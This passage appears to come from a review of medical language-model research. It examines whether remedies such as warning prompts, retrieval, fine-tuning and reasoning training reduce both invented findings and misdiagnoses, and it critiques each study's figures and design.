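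None of these studies examined whether the same internal components contribute to both invented findings and misdiagnoses. Researchers could test this by suppressing the components that promote invention while a model works through complete and incomplete autopsy files. If diagnosis also improved on files where the invented finding was irrelevant to the cause of death, and general ability stayed the same, that would be much more direct evidence of a shared mechanism.

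## Do remedies for one failure leave the other unchanged?

The two failures usually improved or worsened together in the few studies that changed one thing about a model or its input and measured both. For example, adding clinical context to radiology images raised accuracy and reduced hallucination in all seven models tested. The clearest exception is an image model that answered more accurately after retraining but described the images less well. Most studies of remedies measured only one failure, so they can't show what happened to the other.

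### One change, two measurements

Comparing finished models makes it hard to tell what caused a difference between them. Gemini 1.5 Pro diagnosed the gastrointestinal cases better than its predecessor and also fabricated more, but the two models differed in much of their design and training. If researchers change only the prompt, or retrain one model in only one respect, any reliable difference in the output must come from that change.

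Researchers have to measure both failures on the same reports, because a count of fabrications alone can show the same improvement whether diagnosis gets better, gets worse, or stays the same. Suppose a model invents a toxicology result in 40 of 100 autopsy reports and names the right cause of death in 70. A new instruction then cuts the invented results to 10. If the number of correct diagnoses stays at 70, the instruction probably acted on something that matters only for fabrication. If it rises to 80, the invented results may have been misleading the model, or the instruction may have made it use the record better. If it falls to 50 because the model now declines to name a cause in 30 reports, the model may only have become less willing to answer.

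Showing that a remedy left diagnosis unchanged also requires a large sample. If 70% of diagnoses are right in each of two separate groups of 100 reports, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is ±13 percentage points. Testing the model on the same cases before and after the remedy usually narrows this interval, but a small study could still miss a substantial effect.

### Warning the model about false details

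The best-known test of a remedy added a warning to the prompt. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 patient cases, each with one made-up detail such as a laboratory test, physical sign or disease. Six models answered with default settings, with the warning, and with the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at zero.

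The cautionary prompt lowered the average hallucination rate from 66% to 44% of responses. For GPT-4o, the best of the six models, the rate fell from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to zero made no significant difference. At that setting a model gives roughly its most likely answer, so going along with the false detail was probably its usual response rather than an occasional error.

Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025) describes the prompt as a one-line reminder that the input could contain inaccuracies. A response counted as a hallucination if it endorsed the false detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid. It passed if it expressed doubt or never mentioned the detail, so a model could pass without detecting the error.

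Omar and colleagues measured how models handled the false detail, not how many patients they diagnosed correctly, so their result can't show whether the warning improved diagnosis, worsened it or had no effect. The warning could worsen diagnosis, because a model that expects errors in the record might also dismiss a genuine but unusual test result. Researchers could check by scoring the diagnoses and including cases where the unusual detail is true.

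A follow-up on a newer model makes ignorance a less likely explanation for the errors. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on a planted detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. A single mitigation prompt cut GPT-5's rate to 7.67%, apparently below GPT-4o's rate with a mitigation prompt, though the two prompts may not have been identical. A short prompt adds little medical knowledge, so GPT-5 could presumably have questioned most of these details without it. However, GPT-5 may also have passed some cases by leaving out anything unusual, and the test didn't establish how the prompt affected its diagnoses.

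Accepting a false detail planted in the record is also a different failure from inventing a missing one, and the same instruction could reduce one error while increasing the other. Telling a model to rely strictly on the record should discourage it from inventing a toxicology result, but might make it more likely to accept a false result that someone had typed in. Warning the model that the record may be wrong should make it question the typed result, but gives it no particular reason to leave an empty section blank.

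The two errors overlap when a model elaborates on a false detail from the user. If a user asks about a test that doesn't exist and the model gives a normal range for it, the model has invented that range. Even so, the rates of 44% and 7.67% don't measure how often a warned model would fill in missing results. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a larger study with the same limit. That study used more than a million prompts to test whether nine models repeated false claims from sources such as realistic hospital notes.

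### Blocking invented findings

*Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* comes closer to measuring fabrication in the strict sense. The researchers tested OpenManus, an agent system in which a language model carries out a task in several steps, on simulated patients and counted the patient statements and measurements it made up. A module based on another model, Llama 4, was meant to block these fabrications.

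The original system produced 728 fabrications in 214 cases, and 196 of them got past the module. In one modified version 113 got through, and in another 94 did. The number of cases in which unblocked fabrications affected the diagnosis fell from 149 to 93 in the first modified version and 77 in the second.

This is weak evidence that invented findings cause wrong diagnoses, because the number of affected cases fell almost in proportion to the number of inventions that got through. There were 0.76 affected cases per unblocked invention in the original system and 0.82 in both modified versions. "Affected" may therefore mean little more than that at least one invention got through, and an affected diagnosis can still be correct. The counts show that the modified systems let fewer inventions through, but not that they diagnosed more patients correctly.

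### Giving the model better information

Another approach is to give a model knowledge it may lack, through retrieval or fine-tuning. In retrieval, software searches documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on examples of the task. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* (Prabha, Collaco and colleagues, 2026) tested both on Gemini 2.5 Flash and measured hallucination and accuracy on the same answers. The task was to advise patients after surgery, not to diagnose them.

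The test had 120 questions about recovery from surgery, including 20 about emergencies, and 30 off-topic questions that the model should have declined. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each answer with a reference answer and scored hallucination from 1 (none) to 5 (severe). A clinical expert's average scores were almost the same.

| | Original model | Fine-tuning | Retrieval | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
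| **Average hallucination score** | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| **Correct answers about surgery** | 85.0% | 90.8% | 91.7% | 96.7% |
| **Off-topic questions declined** | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| **Average length in words** | 562 | 105 | 113 | 145 |

All three modified systems hallucinated significantly less than the original, but only the combination was significantly more accurate on the surgical questions. Fine-tuning and retrieval alone produced seven and eight more correct answers out of 120, respectively. These gains are too small to rule out chance, but that doesn't show that accuracy was unchanged. A five-point score on 150 questions can detect a smaller improvement than a count of right and wrong answers on 120.

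Something other than the added knowledge may have reduced the hallucination scores. The original model received only the question, while the modified systems also received instructions, including when to decline. If all 30 of the original model's off-topic answers scored 5 for hallucination and a modified system's answers to the same questions all scored 1, those questions alone would account for 0.8 of the 0.9 to 1.1 points separating the averages. The original model's answers were also about four to five times as long, so they could include more claims that weren't in the reference answer. Prabha and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in prompts probably contributed to the fall in hallucination. Both failures decreased, but the experiment changed too many things at once to show why.

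Better information also greatly changes which wrong answers models give. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changes that make models more accurate also make them safer. It compared 34 models, with 0.5 to 685 billion parameters, on 200 written multiple-choice radiology questions, varying the information in the prompt and the computation used for each answer.

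They defined safety by the kind of wrong answer a model chose. A high-risk error is one that could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or serious mismanagement if someone acted on it. Dangerous overconfidence means sticking to a risky wrong answer when asked the same question repeatedly. Two other measures covered options that directly supported an unsafe decision and options that contradicted a clinician's explanation of the case.

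The table shows averages for the 34 models. The third column, calculated from the other figures, gives the share of all wrong answers that were high-risk.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | High-risk errors | High-risk share of wrong answers | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Question only** | 73.5% | 12.0% | 45% | 8.0% |
| **Clinician's explanation** | 94.1% | 2.6% | 44% | 1.6% |
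| **Explanation plus a distracting sentence** | 92.5% | 3.5% | 47% | 2.3% |
| **Standard retrieval** | 76.0% | 9.6% | 40% | 5.7% |
| **Multi-step retrieval** | 78.1% | 10.3% | 47% | 8.0% |
| **As much retrieved text as fits** | 74.0% | 10.6% | 41% | 6.0% |

Accuracy and safety diverge most clearly when standard retrieval, which searches once, is compared with multi-step retrieval, which searches and reasons in stages before writing a report for the model. Multi-step retrieval raised accuracy by 2.1 points, but it also raised high-risk errors by 0.7 points and dangerous overconfidence by 2.3. The other two safety measures improved, with answers that contradicted the clinician's explanation falling from 11.7% to 9.0% and answers that directly supported an unsafe decision falling from 1.9% to 1.6%.

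The divergence is smaller than the paper's title suggests. In every condition, between 40% and 47% of wrong answers were high-risk, so high-risk errors mostly rose and fell with errors in general. Dangerous overconfidence increased by fewer than five questions per model. Every model received the same retrieved report for a given question, so one misleading report could have affected many models at once. This makes the 34 results much less independent than they appear.

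Wind and colleagues conclude that deployment conditions matter more than the choice of model. The condition accounted for 43% of the variation in accuracy and 45% of the variation in high-risk errors, while model family accounted for 9% and 8%. In two of the six conditions, the models read an explanation written by someone who knew the correct answer. The researchers treat these two conditions as an upper limit on what evidence can achieve, but including them must also inflate the share of variation due to the condition. Using extra computation to take a majority vote over repeated answers changed average accuracy and high-risk errors by less than one point.

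None of these figures measures fabrication, because a model that only picks an option can't invent a finding. The study separates more harmful wrong answers from less harmful ones, but both are diagnostic failures. It can't show whether retrieval would stop a model from inventing a toxicology result.

### Correcting one stage of the reasoning

*ClinHallu* tests this more precisely by correcting individual stages of the model's reasoning. In one example, the model describes bright fluid in a brain scan, recalls that fluid looks bright on one type of MRI (T2-weighted) and dark on another (T1-weighted), and then concludes that the scan is T2-weighted. The researchers corrected the description, the recalled knowledge or both, but always left the conclusion to the model.

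The table gives the average gain in accuracy, in percentage points, for 11 models on four sets of questions.

| Question set | Description replaced | Knowledge replaced | Sum of these two gains | Both replaced together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **VQA-RAD** | +15.5 | +4.6 | 20.1 | +20.0 |
| **PathVQA** | +12.7 | +12.3 | 25.0 | +22.1 |
| **MedFrameQA** | +13.2 | +15.7 | 28.9 | +24.7 |
| **MedXpertQA** | +13.8 | +33.4 | 47.2 | +43.4 |

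Poor descriptions caused most of the errors on VQA-RAD, and faulty knowledge caused most of them on MedXpertQA. Replacing both stages together gained nearly as much as the sum of replacing each alone, especially on VQA-RAD. This suggests that the two replacements mostly corrected different answers, although some questions may have needed both replacements, which could hide an overlap. Wrong descriptions and wrong knowledge therefore seem to be largely separate sources of wrong answers.

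Replacing the description on MedXpertQA corrected 42% of the wrong answers but also made 22% of the right ones wrong. Some of these changes may be noise, because the model generated its reasoning at a temperature of 0.7, at which it can answer the same question differently on a second attempt. A control run that regenerated the answers without any correction would show how many changed by chance.

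The researchers also conclude that reasoning is not the main bottleneck, because the models made relatively few errors in the last stage when given the reference description and knowledge. But a model wrote those references, and another model kept only the ones that supported the correct answer without conflicting conclusions. Combining them is much easier than diagnosing a patient whose findings suggest different diagnoses. In the scan example, the answer follows almost directly from the description and the recalled rule.

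Replacing a stage shows where an answer went wrong, but it doesn't change the model. The researchers also retrained one model, Qwen3.5-9B, on different parts of the reference reasoning, then measured its accuracy and hallucination. The hallucination figures below are the share of image descriptions that a judging model marked as containing hallucinations, which can be misreadings or inventions.

| Training material | VQA-RAD accuracy | VQA-RAD hallucination | PathVQA accuracy | PathVQA hallucination |
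|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No retraining** | 80.4% | 32.3% | 72.7% | 34.7% |
| **Answers only** | 82.8% | 28.2% | 73.6% | 32.8% |
| **Descriptions** | 82.2% | 22.8% | 77.1% | 30.2% |
| **Knowledge** | 81.9% | 31.5% | 75.6% | 44.8% |
| **Descriptions and knowledge** | 82.5% | 27.0% | 77.9% | 28.0% |
| **All three stages** | 83.7% | 22.6% | 78.8% | 27.6% |

In nine of the ten comparisons with the original model, accuracy rose and hallucination fell. The exception was training on knowledge alone, which raised accuracy on PathVQA by 2.9 points but increased hallucinated descriptions by 10.1 points. On VQA-RAD, the same training raised accuracy by 1.5 points but increased errors in the recalled knowledge from 6.2% to 11.0%.

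A single cause that always affects accuracy and hallucination in the same direction can't produce that exception. The exception is also hard to explain if the model's answers depend heavily on its written descriptions, since the descriptions got worse while the answers got better. Differences in size or pretraining can't explain it either, because the comparison starts from one model.

However, a model trained to write only about medical knowledge may describe images less well even if it still recognizes what they show as well as before, which could also explain the result. The result also comes from one model and one kind of training, and the researchers call training on knowledge alone "less stable". It needs to be replicated before it can count as strong evidence.

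The joint improvements are also open to question because the researchers produced the training texts and the reference descriptions with the same procedure. Retraining could therefore have taught the model to describe images as the references do, which might lower its hallucination score without improving its visual perception.

### Training models to reason

Training a model to reason before it answers could plausibly affect the two failures differently. Longer reasoning gives the model more chances to consider other diagnoses and notice missing results, but also more chances to invent support for its first diagnosis.

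Training on all three stages in *ClinHallu* is a simple form of reasoning training, because the model imitates written reasoning. The added reasoning improved accuracy and reduced hallucinated descriptions compared with training only on answers, which controls for the benefit of practising the questions. Accuracy was 0.9 points higher on VQA-RAD and 5.2 points higher on PathVQA, and the rate of hallucinated descriptions was 5.6 and 5.2 points lower, respectively.

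The "thinking" models in ClinMM-Bench got worse on both measures instead. The two failures moved together in both studies, but reasoning helped in only one. One possible reason is that imitating approved reasoning differs from how many commercial reasoning models are trained, which often involves rewarding correct final answers. If abstaining earns no reward, models should guess more, according to Kalai and colleagues. Neither study tested this prediction, because neither measured abstention.

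Other evidence covers only diagnosis. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* found that DeepSeek-R1 and a reasoning version of GPT-4o were better at diagnosis and at analyzing medical records than their general-purpose counterparts. The study's safety test measured whether models refuse to produce disinformation, not whether they invent findings about a patient. GPT-5 also listed the correct diagnosis more often with its reasoning mode on, but that experiment did not count fabrications. These results therefore don't show whether models fabricate more, less or just as much when they reason better.

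Any study that measures both failures must also account for response length, because reasoning training can make responses longer and so more likely to contain at least one fabrication. ClinMM-Bench avoids this problem by measuring hallucination as a share of statements, so longer output alone can't explain why the thinking models it tested scored worse.
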